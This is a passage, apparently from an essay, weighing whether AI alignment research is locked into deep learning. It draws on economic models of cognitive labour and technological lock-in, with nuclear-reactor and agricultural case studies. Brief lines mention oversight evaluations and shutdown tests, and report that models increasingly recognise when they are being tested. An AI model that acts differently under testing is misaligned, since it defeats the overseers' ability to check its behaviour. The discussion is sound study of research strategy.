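More recent evidence has made some researchers much less worried. The online publication Transformer describes several of them in *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026). Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK research funder ARIA, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

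One reason for optimism is that developers came to train models on human writing. In 2019, leading researchers were still debating whether an AI could ever understand human values, and it was hard to see how a system like AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, would acquire them. Language models learn a good deal about values from the text they are trained to predict. A participant in the online discussion *Dialogue* reports once believing that an AI could easily have strategic skill without moral skill. This person now thinks the most efficient way to become strategically capable involves learning nearly all human concepts, which makes alignment much easier.

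Progress has also been gradual enough for developers to adjust their safeguards from one model to the next. Researchers create misaligned models to test remedies on them. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told the publication Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected.

These developments support the majority's choice of subject, but alignment researchers deserve less credit than they might seem to. Developers trained models on human text to make them capable, so the most important good news was largely a by-product. The gradual pace and the results on oversight are better evidence for prosaic methods, because those methods depend on testing and correction.

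The evidence also comes mostly from systems whose work people can still check. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said researchers were still working on "easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt expects many things to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Wentworth's postmortem is about those later systems, so success so far is only a partial answer to it.

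### Is the influence of popular methods "undue"?

An online exchange soon after GPT-3's release in 2020 comes closer to Dosi's exclusion effect. One writer, who worked in a computational cognitive science laboratory, worried that the popularity of current AI methods might unduly influence alignment researchers. Another asked why the influence was "undue", arguing that with no other information, one should pay most attention to the approach that is doing best.

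The first writer answered that popularity had been a poor guide before. Expert systems were the great hope of the 1980s, and Bayesian nonparametrics, a family of flexible statistical models, had been fashionable about ten years before the exchange. At a debate at a major AI conference in 2019, most of the audience voted against the field's continued focus on machine learning, though most of the conference's papers were about it. Someone there suggested, to some laughter, that people wrote such papers because those got published.

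The second writer accepted that researchers follow fashions, but still thought deep learning might be the best bet. There were a hundred other plausible directions, and an alignment researcher had little hope of guessing which would come next. The far more numerous AI researchers could explore alternatives while alignment researchers followed the leading method and stayed ready to switch. The writer thought that a field of a million people should certainly diversify, but that alignment was still small enough to concentrate, as a field of five almost certainly should.

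The second writer's position has done much better as a forecast about technology. But the first writer was also concerned that describing all human motivation as "reward", a term from reinforcement learning, may hide the fact that people act for reasons and fit small goals into larger plans. The second writer replied that a reward is only a way to encourage certain outputs, and that a model can learn what people want from text. This is a good answer if the aim is a system that does a task as its user meant it. It is less convincing for a researcher trying to define human values, who could end up treating a convenient training signal as the definition, a mistake that the success of deep learning would not correct.

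### How much should a field spend on its second choice?

Philosophers of science have studied the second writer's point about size mathematically. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that X-rays are more likely to work, so they all use them. If only guesswork can succeed, they never find the structure, although each of them made a reasonable choice. Kitcher also had real cases in mind, such as continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that no available force could move the continents, but a few people kept working on the theory, and he thought this was good for geology.

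In one version of his model, the chance that an approach succeeds is

p(1 − e^(−kx))

where x is the effort spent on it, p is the chance of success with unlimited effort, and k sets how quickly effort pays off. Each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before.

Suppose a field has ten units of effort and k is 0.3. The leading approach has p = 0.5 and the minority approach has p = 0.1. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for alignment. The table shows the chance that at least one approach succeeds.

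| Effort on leading and minority approach | Outcomes independent | Both cannot succeed | Minority approach can work only if leading one can |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 9 and 1 | 48.0% | 49.2% | 46.8% |
| 8 and 2 | 47.9% | 50.0% | 45.9% |
| 6 and 4 | 45.8% | 48.7% | 42.9% |

If the two approaches' outcomes are independent, moving one of the leading approach's ten units to the minority approach raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only about 0.5 percentage points. The leading approach's chance of success falls by 0.9 points, a small loss because its tenth unit added little. The minority approach adds 1.4 points, counting only cases in which the leading approach fails. The best amount for the minority approach is about 1.3 units, and giving it four is worse than giving it none.

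Whether to divide the effort at all depends on a comparison of odds. If N is the total effort, a field with independent outcomes should divide it only when

kN > ln{[p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₂/(1 − p₂)]}

Here the odds are 1 to 1 for the leading approach and 1 to 9 for the other, so the right-hand side is ln 9, or about 2.2. With ten units of effort, kN is 3. With only seven, kN would be 2.1 and the whole field should work on the leading approach. The second forum writer was therefore right that a small field has good reason to concentrate, but that reason weakens as the field grows. Even with ten units, the minority approach should get nothing if its p is below about 0.047.

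The relation between the two approaches' outcomes matters even more. Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods could not both succeed. Under that assumption, the minority approach helps only where the leading one fails, and it should get about 2.3 units. If it can work only in situations where the leading approach can work too, it should get none. Much of the argument about agent foundations is about whether it could succeed where present methods fail. Wentworth expects present methods to fail on the hardest problems, and would want some people working on whatever might succeed there. Someone who thinks theory will arrive too late to help in those cases has much less reason to fund it.

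Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people works on them. With such methods, a lone theorist might contribute almost nothing, and a funder would do better to support one team of ten than ten programmes with one person each. Several theoretical programmes in alignment have only two or three people, which would be too few if their methods work this way.

Researchers may not divide themselves well among approaches. Kitcher hoped that ambition might help, since a scientist who wants a prize may prefer a method with fewer rivals. Ambition doesn't help with the invented numbers. If each unit is one researcher, someone who shares the leading approach with nine others has a 4.8% chance of winning, while the first person to leave would have a 2.6% chance. Everybody therefore stays, even though the field would do better if one person left.

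Michael Strevens, building on Kitcher's approach, argued that giving all the credit to whoever succeeds first leads to a nearly ideal division of labour. But such models assume that scientists know what everyone else is doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, dropped that assumption in a simulation with 500 scientists and two equally rewarding projects, one of which needed more people to succeed. As the scientists saw less of what others were doing, more of them chose the easier project. When they could see only their near neighbours, nobody worked on the harder one. A field can therefore concentrate on tractable problems even if nobody avoids the hard ones out of discomfort. Alignment researchers probably know more than these simulated scientists about who is working on what, because the field is small and publishes reviews of itself.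 They know far less about each approach's chance of success, which the models also assume is known.

All these calculations leave out the cost of retraining people who change methods, which Viola (2015) discusses in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*. They also leave out other sources of money. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, one commenter argued that companies will eventually fix any problem that visibly harms their products, so safety-minded researchers gain little by fixing it early and should work on problems that are harder to see. Another replied that a problem can be visible enough for a company to work on it but not visible enough for the world to wait for a solution. Both points seem right, and together they favour spending some philanthropic money on less visible problems, but they don't show that agent foundations is the best of these.

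### Which observations would separate bias from good judgment?

One way to help tell is to look at what researchers do when a method disappoints them. Somebody who works on debate because they expect it to help with more capable models should be able to say in advance which result would change their mind. If such results arrive and people move on, they were following the evidence, but if they stay and find a new justification each time, Wentworth's account looks more plausible. Ngo wants people to publish the beliefs their decisions depend on, so that others can check what they do when those beliefs turn out to be false. DeepMind's safety plan partly does this by stating its assumptions.

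Interviews with people who gave up on hard problems would help to separate Wentworth's two explanations. In the first, Alice can explain in detail why latent knowledge is a difficult problem and leaves it for that reason, while in the second, Carol turns away before she understands the difficulty. If most people who leave resemble Alice, the field may be giving up on some problems for good reasons.

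Funders could test their own judgment by asking reviewers to rate proposals separately for importance and chance of success, while varying whether a proposal includes an experiment on a current model. Including such an experiment might reasonably raise the rating for chance of success. If it also raised the rating for importance when the underlying problem was the same, the reviewers would be mistaking testability for importance. Repeating the test with physicists and mathematicians from outside the field would show whether working in deep learning makes the effect stronger.

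One could test whether commercial incentives are responsible by comparing problems that are equally easy to study but differ in their value to a product. Tractability would not explain why researchers neglect the less commercially valuable problems. If researchers at companies avoid those problems and researchers at non-profits do not, that would support Ngo's explanation.

Funding more theory would also help answer the question, although it would take years. When a field divides its effort well, a little more work does about as much good on one approach as on another. If newly funded theorists soon produced results that changed how other people train or test models, the field had probably been neglecting theory. If most ended up like Alice, the majority had probably judged theory's chances correctly.

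Comparing generations of models may provide the strongest evidence. If the majority's priorities are sound, most methods developed on one generation should work on the next, or fail in ways their developers expected and were watching for. The priorities would look less sound if methods kept failing in ways that theorists had described years earlier and that no experimenter had thought worth testing.

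## What could keep AI and its safety research on the present path?

Even if most alignment researchers are right to work on neural networks now, they may find it hard to stop if the reasons for doing so change. Each company that builds a data centre and each student who learns to train networks makes deep learning a little more attractive to the next person or company choosing an approach. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption, and it is compatible with the diminishing returns of scaling. A developer may gain less from each extra dollar spent on computation. But each extra developer who uses neural networks still makes them more useful to the others by improving shared software, training staff and giving chip makers a reason to design for them.

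### How a small lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how increasing returns can decide a contest between two technologies without anyone choosing foolishly. Adopters arrive one at a time, in random order, and each picks technology A or technology B for good. Half of them are R-types, who prefer A, and half are S-types, who prefer B. Everyone also gains from each earlier adoption of the technology they pick. An online summary, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, gives the S-type's payoffs as

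a_S + s·n_A from choosing A, and b_S + s·n_B from choosing B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology, a_S and b_S are what the S-type would get from each if nobody else used it, and s is the gain from each earlier adopter. The S-type therefore gives up B and chooses A once

n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s

Suppose S-types prefer B by 10 and gain 2 from each earlier adopter of the technology they choose. The threshold is then a lead of five adopters for A, at which an S-type is indifferent. When A is six ahead, its lead is worth 12 to an S-type, more than the 10 lost by giving up B. The S-type chooses A, the lead grows to seven, and every later adopter also chooses A. If R-types have the mirror-image preferences, all later adopters choose B once it is six ahead.

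Until one side gets that far, people follow their own tastes, and A's lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. If indifferent adopters also follow their tastes, A's chance of winning from a lead of x is (x + 6)/12. (The online summary has this formula the wrong way round.) A's chance starts at 50%, but rises to 75% if the first three adopters are all R-types. On average, the contest is settled after only 36 adopters, and the order in which they arrive determines the winner.

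The winner then becomes steadily harder to dislodge. When A is six ahead, an S-type gains only 2 by choosing it, so a subsidy of 3 for B would win S-types back. When A is 100 ahead, the subsidy would have to exceed 190. Arthur (1983) concluded in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, that small subsidies cannot revive the losing technology and that large ones may tip the whole market the other way.

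Arthur also described conditions under which lock-in need not happen. If the gains from adoption level off, both technologies can survive. Some technologies become less attractive as they spread because users compete for something scarce. Power companies, for example, run out of good sites for hydroelectric dams. AI developers similarly compete for chips and electricity. If people's preferences vary widely, there is no sharp threshold, because those who care most about B hold out longest.

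### When is lock-in a mistake?

In the model above, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur's second example gives all adopters the same preferences and lets B improve faster than A:

| Earlier adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 31 |

The first adopter compares a payoff of 10 from A with 4 from B and chooses A. The second also chooses A, and nobody ever adopts B, although a market with many users would do better with B.

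In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis objected that economists were confusing three different situations. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second degree, people later regret the choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In the third degree, a better path was known and feasible, but people still failed to take it. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third degree as a market failure, and they think it is rare because anyone who knows of a better path can usually profit by moving people onto it.

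Arthur's own table illustrates their point. Suppose a company owns B and knows all the payoffs. It could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each, 90 in total, to match what they would have got from A. The third group of ten is indifferent, and later adopters prefer B without a subsidy. The company could charge those later adopters, up to the hundredth, as much as 840 in total for B's advantage over A. The owner of A might offer subsidies too, but would have less to gain.

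Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the contest between the Betamax and VHS home video formats, which others had used as an example of the worse product winning. Sony began selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market virtually to itself for almost two years. RCA introduced VHS machines in 1977. The two formats were technically very similar, but VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer. By mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one in the United States. On this account, buyers quickly abandoned the early leader because they preferred VHS. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the claim that the QWERTY keyboard survives despite a much better alternative, and wrote that nobody had yet convincingly documented a market that sustained an avoidable error.

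The economic historian Douglas Puffert replies in *Path Dependence* that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight. People may commit to a technology before anyone knows which will turn out better, and history then matters even if nobody was at fault. Liebowitz and Margolis's degrees measure whether someone could have avoided a mistake, but people worried about an AI catastrophe also care how bad the mistake is, and a second-degree error could be disastrous.

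Nobody has shown that developers knew of a better way to build capable AI and passed it over, so one can reasonably suspect at most second-degree path dependence in the technology itself. Safety is a harder case for Liebowitz and Margolis, because their remedy requires somebody to profit from the better path. A company with a safer kind of AI could charge its customers for reliability, but it could not charge everyone else whose risk fell. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that economists cite missing markets, and affected people who are not yet born, as reasons a good path might not be taken, and both reasons apply to the risk of a catastrophe from AI.

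### Chips that suit one kind of program

The history of deep learning includes something close to Arthur's chance events. Sara Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. For decades, the available tools suited neural networks poorly. Then researchers discovered that graphics chips, developed for video games, were very good at training them.

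The sociologists Koch and Peterson (2024) describe in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* how much graphics chips mattered. AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, had nearly the same design as a network from 1989. But its creators could train it on these chips, so they made it far larger, with 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points lower than any rival's.

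Hooker warns that chip makers now specialise their products for the winning approach, which makes it more expensive to try anything else. Capsule networks, for example, which group their units to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, run badly on specialised chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises a similar worry that hardware tuned to transformers could lead developers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right.

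Both examples are neural networks that learn from data, so they show how hardware can favour one design within the paradigm. A more distant alternative is the spiking network, whose units respond only when their inputs change, as biological neurons do. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) note in *Should attention be all we need?* that researchers have proposed spiking networks since the 1990s. These networks would use much less energy but have never become popular, largely because they are hard to run on standard hardware.

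Researchers also influence chip makers. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a market for it. The hardware lottery cannot directly explain why agent foundations is so small, since theorists need very little computing power.

### Did AI research narrow?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, examined whether deep learning had crowded out other subjects. They downloaded 1.84 million papers from a public preprint archive, up to August 2020, and picked out the ones on AI. An algorithm then grouped words that tend to occur together in the abstracts, which gave more than 550 usable topics. They measured diversity by how evenly the papers were spread over the topics, by how different the topics were from each other, and by a combination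 of the two.

On the first and last measures, diversity rose steeply after 2012 and levelled off around 2017. On the measure of difference alone, it grew earlier and more smoothly. Klinger and colleagues read this as broadly consistent with a narrowing, but a plateau after a steep rise is weak evidence of one. Their topics also include many applications, such as medical scans and recommendation systems, so a field in which everybody used the same technique could still score as diverse. Diversity rose fastest while deep learning was taking over, as researchers applied it to one subject after another.

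In equal-sized samples of papers published after 2015, Klinger and colleagues found that papers with a company among their contributors were less diverse on every measure than those without. The difference is less clear among individual organisations. In 18 regressions on 188 organisations, the effect of being a company was clearly distinguishable from zero in only five, and in all five companies were narrower. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

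Papers involving a company received 26.5 citations on average, compared with 13.6 for other papers. The ratio was still about two to one after allowing for topic and year of publication. Companies could therefore be steering other researchers towards their own interests, but Klinger and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, and the gap could have other explanations. The most prestigious universities collaborate most with companies, and good work attracts citations whoever pays for it.

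### What benchmarks reward

Koch and Peterson counted techniques, which makes their evidence more direct. They call the result an "epistemic monoculture", after farms that grow a single crop, and trace it to a decision in the 1980s by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Funding for AI had collapsed after symbolic methods failed to deliver what their supporters promised. Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed paying for progress that the agency could measure. Teams would compete on the same task, and the team whose program gave the most accurate answers on new data would win the grant.

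The first contest, in 1987, was to transcribe recorded speech. A statistical program narrowly beat one with hand-written rules, and the next year it won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such programs as "dumb engineering". Such contests became known as benchmarking, and they settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

Benchmarks had a drawback, however, because they scored only accuracy. Through the 1990s and 2000s, researchers still gave some credit for other virtues. For example, papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which rewarded programs that could learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone largely replaced these plots. Once a higher score became the main way to get published, the safest career choice was to make small improvements to the current best system.

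Koch and Peterson estimated how many papers appeared on each technique from 1993 to 2018. Research on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while research on the other techniques stayed roughly level. Arthur's model would produce a similar pattern, since newcomers all choose one technology while people already using the other continue with it. A fair contest that deep learning deserved to win would also produce this pattern, and deep learning's margin in image recognition suggests that it deserved to win on accuracy. It remains unclear whether a different scoring rule would have sustained research on more approaches.

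Koch and Peterson concede that the monoculture has been extraordinarily productive, and they present this success as a challenge to the belief that science needs free exploration. They also retell a 2017 dispute in which Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, accepting an award at a leading conference, compared deep learning to alchemy because it worked without anyone knowing why. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, replied that people who stick to methods they have a theory for and ignore ones that work better are like people who look for their lost keys under a street light instead of where they lost them. Wentworth makes the same comparison about alignment researchers who prefer experiments. It fits both groups because theorists and experimenters each have questions they find easy to answer.

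### The cost of switching

Researchers who abandon neural networks also give up what the field has built around them. Fishman and Hancox-Li list the main losses: free software libraries that took years to write, researchers' practical sense of how to get a network working, and a huge body of published results. A team trying to build a competitive image classifier on some other principle would start with none of these. Each decision to stay with networks adds to these resources, which makes staying even easier relative to leaving.

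They support this with examples but do not measure the loss itself. In metric learning, where a program learns to judge how similar two items are, other researchers found that a decade of apparently better methods had produced very little progress after they accounted for the growth in computing power. In computer vision, many researchers moved to transformers, though an older kind of network with the same refinements does about as well on large image collections. Both examples show that researchers can follow a fashion for poor reasons, but both took place within deep learning, so they do not show that anyone overlooked a good alternative to it.

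Fishman and Hancox-Li think we can only find out whether another approach would do better by investing a similar amount of effort in it. Liebowitz and Margolis had already encountered this argument in the claim that electric cars might have beaten petrol cars if engineers had spent the twentieth century improving batteries. They complained that nobody can refute such a claim, because it depends on what people would have learned. This is a fair complaint against anyone who says the neglected path was better, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure it was worse.

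### Money already committed

Developers have also spent enormous sums on computing. The AI researcher François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that companies had gone from training runs costing $1 million to ones costing $100 million, for models that were maybe twice as good. He expected them to explore new directions once the current approach stopped yielding much, but thought they could always get a little more out of it by spending more. A scientist at Apple told them that companies prefer this because more data and computation guarantee some improvement, while nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

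Long-term spending commitments can also make it rational to keep an old method when a cheaper one appears. Suppose a company's computing will cost 100, of which it must pay 70 whatever happens, and a new method could do the same work on different equipment for 50. A newcomer would choose the new method, but the company would save only 30 by abandoning its old plans, less than the new method costs, so it carries on. Liebowitz and Margolis see nothing wrong with this kind of decision, because the company must pay the 70 either way. The company might recover some of that money by renting out its computers, which would make switching more attractive.

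This kind of hold should weaken as contracts end and chips wear out, but Puffert uses the example of railways to explain why it may last longer. The usual distance between the rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle. None of the early equipment is still in use, but railways rarely replace their tracks and trains at the same time, so each new part has to fit the old ones. An AI company has the same problem when it replaces its chips but keeps its software, models and the engineers who understand them.

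In its plan, Google DeepMind treats this accumulated capital and expertise as a reason to expect deep learning to continue. But most of the money buys computation, which other methods could use if they relied on similar arithmetic. Investment therefore ties developers more to AI that needs a lot of computation than to any particular network design. The concentration that Moggi describes may also make change easier in one respect, because a handful of companies could change the direction of AI if they wanted to, while millions of typists would find it hard to agree on a new keyboard.

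Investors could weaken deep learning's dominance by withdrawing their money. If capital becomes expensive, methods that need less computing become more attractive. As a precedent, DARPA was able to reorganise AI research in the 1980s because earlier funding had collapsed.

A slump could just as well strengthen deep learning's position. Falling demand would make chips cheaper, and investors short of money might drop unproven alternatives first. Cimoli and Dosi would expect developers to respond to financial pressure mainly by making their existing models more efficient. In the 1980s, researchers also had a rival method ready that soon won contests, and having that method may have mattered more than the shortage of money.

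Governments could fund alternatives, but Arthur's point about small subsidies applies. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. Klinger and colleagues say that officials know less than researchers about which neglected ideas are any good, and are under pressure to back whatever already works. They suggest combining research grants with rules that make companies pay for their systems' failures, which would give the companies a reason to explore alternatives too.

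### What does safety research add?

Safety research is tiny compared with these investments, but it can add to their effect. Tools that make trained networks acceptable to customers and regulators become more valuable as more people use such networks, and a new kind of AI would initially lack them. Safety methods can also become entrenched, so that researchers keep using them after the technology has changed.

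The skills of trained staff mainly help to preserve current safety methods. Safety teams are too small to decide what kind of AI their companies build, but their experience with neural network experiments makes some research much easier for them than other research. The evidence suggests that they can easily switch topics within neural network research. For example, work on emergent misalignment grew quickly from nothing, and DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders after disappointing results.

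Moving from experiments to mathematical theory takes far more retraining. Arthur's model suggests that a newcomer with a mild preference for theory will probably go where the colleagues, jobs and software are, and that only somebody with a very strong preference will join a programme of two people. This fits the small, persistent groups that Arb lists. It also means that a shortage of newcomers in theory is poor evidence that few newcomers think it is valuable.

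Evaluation suites, the sets of tests developers run on each new model, might entrench safety methods for the same reason that benchmarks entrenched deep learning. A developer has to keep the same tests to compare its models from year to year, and researchers may then concentrate on whatever raises the score. This is an inference from Koch and Peterson's history, which covers tests of capability. However, developers have to write new safety tests because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

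Most behavioural tests do little to keep developers committed to deep learning. Biyani and colleagues' shutdown test, for example, needs an agent that can read a request and act on it, however the agent was built. A very different kind of AI could take the same test, and doing so might even help its developers win acceptance. Tests that measure a network's internal activity, by contrast, would have to be redesigned for a system that worked differently. Behavioural tests may, however, entrench the assumption that good behaviour under testing is enough, which Soares and Fallenstein disputed in 2014.

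Laws that refer to training computation mainly hold regulators to one way of working. The threshold in the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the largest training runs, so it gives developers a slight reason to scale less, if it changes their plans at all. It has a stronger effect on regulators, who hire staff and write reporting rules around a quantity that Kembery argues could stop indicating danger.

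The Act can adapt, since the European Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it. Kembery explains how such rules could become outdated, but does not show that governments would be unable to replace them. Safety standards could do more than thresholds to keep AI on its present path. If a standard listed particular tests of trained models as proof of reasonable care, a company that followed it would have some protection from blame, while a company with an unusual design would have to persuade regulators that its own evidence was as good. That would favour both the existing methods and the technology they were made for.

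AI assistants could have the largest effect, but its direction is unclear. Under DeepMind's plan, AI systems may take over more and more of the safety research. Models learn from published work, and far more has been published on neural networks than on agent foundations. If assistants make experiments on networks much easier but do little for theory, they will draw even more people into experiments. They would also give safety researchers a practical reason to stay with deep learning, because the assistants are trained networks.

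But assistants could also remove some of the barriers to switching that Fishman and Hancox-Li describe. A good programming assistant can write the missing software library for a neglected method and teach its user how the method works. Theory might benefit too, because developers can train models on mathematical proofs that a computer checks automatically. Such an assistant could save a theorist months of work on a proof. It would be less help in deciding whether a proposed definition of an agent captures what matters, since no automatic check exists for that. DeepMind's plan describes what its researchers hope to delegate but includes no measurement of how the benefits would divide between experimenters and theorists. One could measure this by giving both groups the same assistants and comparing how much useful work each completed with and without them.

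## Have other dominant technologies steered research in the same way?

Nuclear engineering and agricultural research have each centered on one dominant technology for decades, while some researchers in each field argued for an alternative they thought safer or more sustainable. Economists have described both cases as lock-in, but it is harder to establish whether either field missed a better technology.

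### A reactor designed for submarines

A nuclear reactor produces heat by splitting atoms, and a coolant carries the heat away. Light-water reactors use ordinary water, while other types use gas, liquid sodium or heavy water (water with a heavier form of hydrogen). Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light water to increasing returns. The US Navy adopted light-water reactors early to drive submarines and spent heavily on developing them. When a market for civilian power appeared, light water had a large head start, and it had become the standard by the time its rivals were ready.

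The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who later campaigned for safer reactors, helped bring this about. According to a blog post, Atomic Insights' *Alvin Weinberg's liquid fuel reactors*, Hyman Rickover of the US Navy first favoured sodium, but Weinberg persuaded the Navy that water would suit a submarine better. Weinberg recalled that the Navy chose the design because it was compact and simple, not because it was cheap or inherently safer. So the Navy did compare alternatives, but judged them by the needs of a submarine.

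Public money then helped civilian reactors of all kinds. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017) puts the Atomic Energy Commission's share of federal research spending at about 20% just after the Second World War. Around 40% of the Commission's research budget went to power reactors. The government also took on part of the liability for accidents, a subsidy that by 2005 was worth at least as much as the Commission had spent on civilian reactor research from 1954 to 1972, though the estimate is very uncertain. Because the subsidy covered every type of reactor, it mostly helped the type that was ready to sell. By 1983, 212 of the world's 277 operating power reactors used light water.

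### Safety by adding systems

*The Second Nuclear Era* (Weinberg, Spiewak and colleagues, 1984) explains that a compact reactor core is useful in a submarine but awkward in a power station, because it holds little water to absorb heat. If cooling stops in a large plant, the water warms by about 30°C a minute even after the operators have shut down the chain reaction, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. Backup pumps and power supplies have to start within minutes to keep the core from melting.

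Engineers therefore kept adding protective systems, until a modern plant was "festooned" with them. Hearings on emergency cooling that began in 1972 lasted 23 months and filled 22,000 pages. Earthquake protection added about $150 million to the cost of an average plant, partly for devices that braced the pipes. These devices often failed and made equipment harder to inspect. Staff at 11 power companies told interviewers that so many uncoordinated systems might often make a plant less safe.

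The additions did reduce the calculated risk of an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, changes to American light-water plants cut the calculated chance of a core melt to between a third and a sixth of what it had been. British engineers spent five years improving an American design for a plant called Sizewell B, for example by adding a second containment building and doubling the number of emergency generators to four. Their design had about a hundredth of a typical American plant's calculated chance of a core melt, for roughly 20% more capital cost. These risk estimates come from adding up the chances of many possible sequences of failures. David Freeman, a director of the Tennessee Valley Authority who advised the Weinberg study, pointed out that such analyses had failed to predict Three Mile Island.

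Weinberg and colleagues wanted a reactor whose safety came from physics instead of extra machinery. They favoured PIUS, a Swedish concept in which the core sits inside a large concrete vessel full of water containing boron, which stops the chain reaction. The core's cooling circuit is open to this water, but normal operation keeps the borated water out. If anything disturbs the normal cooling, the borated water flows in by itself, shuts the reactor down and cools it for days. They estimated that a prototype would cost about $500 million, or a third of 1% of what the American fleet of reactors would have cost once complete.

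Scientific American's *Rethinking Nuclear Power* made the case in 1986 for small reactors designed for inherent safety, but such designs stayed marginal for decades. Part of the idea eventually reached the market in a conventional light-water reactor, the AP1000, which uses gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling. China also began running a modular gas-cooled reactor commercially in 2023.

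### Did the industry pass over a better reactor?

*The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that path dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor, even after severe accidents. But PIUS, one such safer design, also used light water, so attachment to that coolant can't explain why it was neglected, though attachment to a familiar way of making reactors safe might. Governments were also willing to pay for the sodium-cooled breeder, a radically different reactor, because it would stretch the supply of uranium.

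A shortage of customers was also much of the reason unconventional reactor designs struggled. Growth in American electricity demand had fallen from 7% a year to little more than 2% by the early 1980s. Power companies had ordered no new reactors of any kind since 1978, so improved conventional designs were struggling too.

No one had shown that the alternatives were better, either. Weinberg and colleagues found that every commercial reactor type, including light water, already met the safety goal that American regulators had proposed. They admitted that the ultrasafe reactors were mostly concepts and that nobody knew what they would cost. One of their advisers, Herbert MacPherson, thought existing plants were safe enough and that every alternative except PIUS could still have a damaging accident. He supported PIUS mainly because the public might never trust the others. Makhijani and Saleska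 (1996), who criticized the whole industry in *The Nuclear Power Deception*, listed "inherently safe" reactors among the industry's myths.

In the nuclear case, most safety work went into protecting the existing design, and much of it succeeded. Nobody spent the $500 million needed to find out whether PIUS was better, so we don't know whether the industry chose wrongly. The case is at most an example of what Liebowitz and Margolis called second-degree path dependence, in which people could not have known better when they chose.

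### Changing the plant or changing the farm

Genetic engineers alter a crop's DNA, for example to make it resist insects, while agroecologists combine crops, trees and helpful insects so that a farm needs fewer chemicals. In *How agricultural research systems shape a technological regime that develops genetic engineering*, Vanloqueren and Baret (2009) treat the two as rival technological paradigms in Dosi's sense. They ask why only genetic engineering flourished when both fields were tiny or non-existent before the early 1970s.

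Biologists learned to recombine DNA in 1973. In 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed patents on microorganisms, and later decisions allowed them on plants. Companies such as Monsanto turned their research towards genetic engineering. American regulators issued no permits for field trials in 1986 but more than 1,000 a year from 1998. Governments supported the field because they associated it with economic growth. At France's national agricultural research institute, the share of jobs going to molecular biologists rose from under 10% in the 1970s to over 20% between 1988 and 1997. One scientist said a project needed a molecular biologist to win European funding.

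Companies had little to gain from agroecology. A farmer can reduce disease by sowing several varieties of barley in one field, but that practice is hard to patent. Much of the benefit from planting trees among crops goes to the public. Agroecology also took more time and land to test. A laboratory can confirm within days that a gene has entered a plant, but researchers needed more than 3,000 hectares of Chinese rice fields to show that mixing rice varieties controls an important disease. Trials with trees take years, which fits poorly with research grants and scientists' need to publish.

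Researchers' expectations also mattered. Many planned for the farms they thought most likely, with large fields of a single crop and plenty of chemicals. Asked why nobody was studying mixtures of varieties to resist fungal disease, one scientist said "it goes against the flow". Vanloqueren and Baret noticed a double standard. Scientists treated the current obstacles to agroecology as permanent, but they didn't treat European consumers' opposition to genetically modified food that way.

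Their evidence comes from 20 to 30 interviews on each of five crops in Belgium and Argentina, along with policy documents and earlier studies. These sources are better suited to discovering mechanisms than to measuring them. They also searched three leading journals and found 358 papers on genetic engineering and one on "agroecological engineering". That comparison exaggerates the gap because the second term, which they chose to put the two fields on an equal footing, is one they say people seldom use. But searches for crop mixtures and agroforestry found only two papers each, so a large gap probably remains.

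Vanloqueren and Baret decline to judge which approach is better, but they report successes for agroecology, such as barley mixtures that cut fungicide use by 80% on 350,000 hectares in East Germany. These few successes show that parts of agroecology worked on a large scale, but not that it would feed as many people everywhere.

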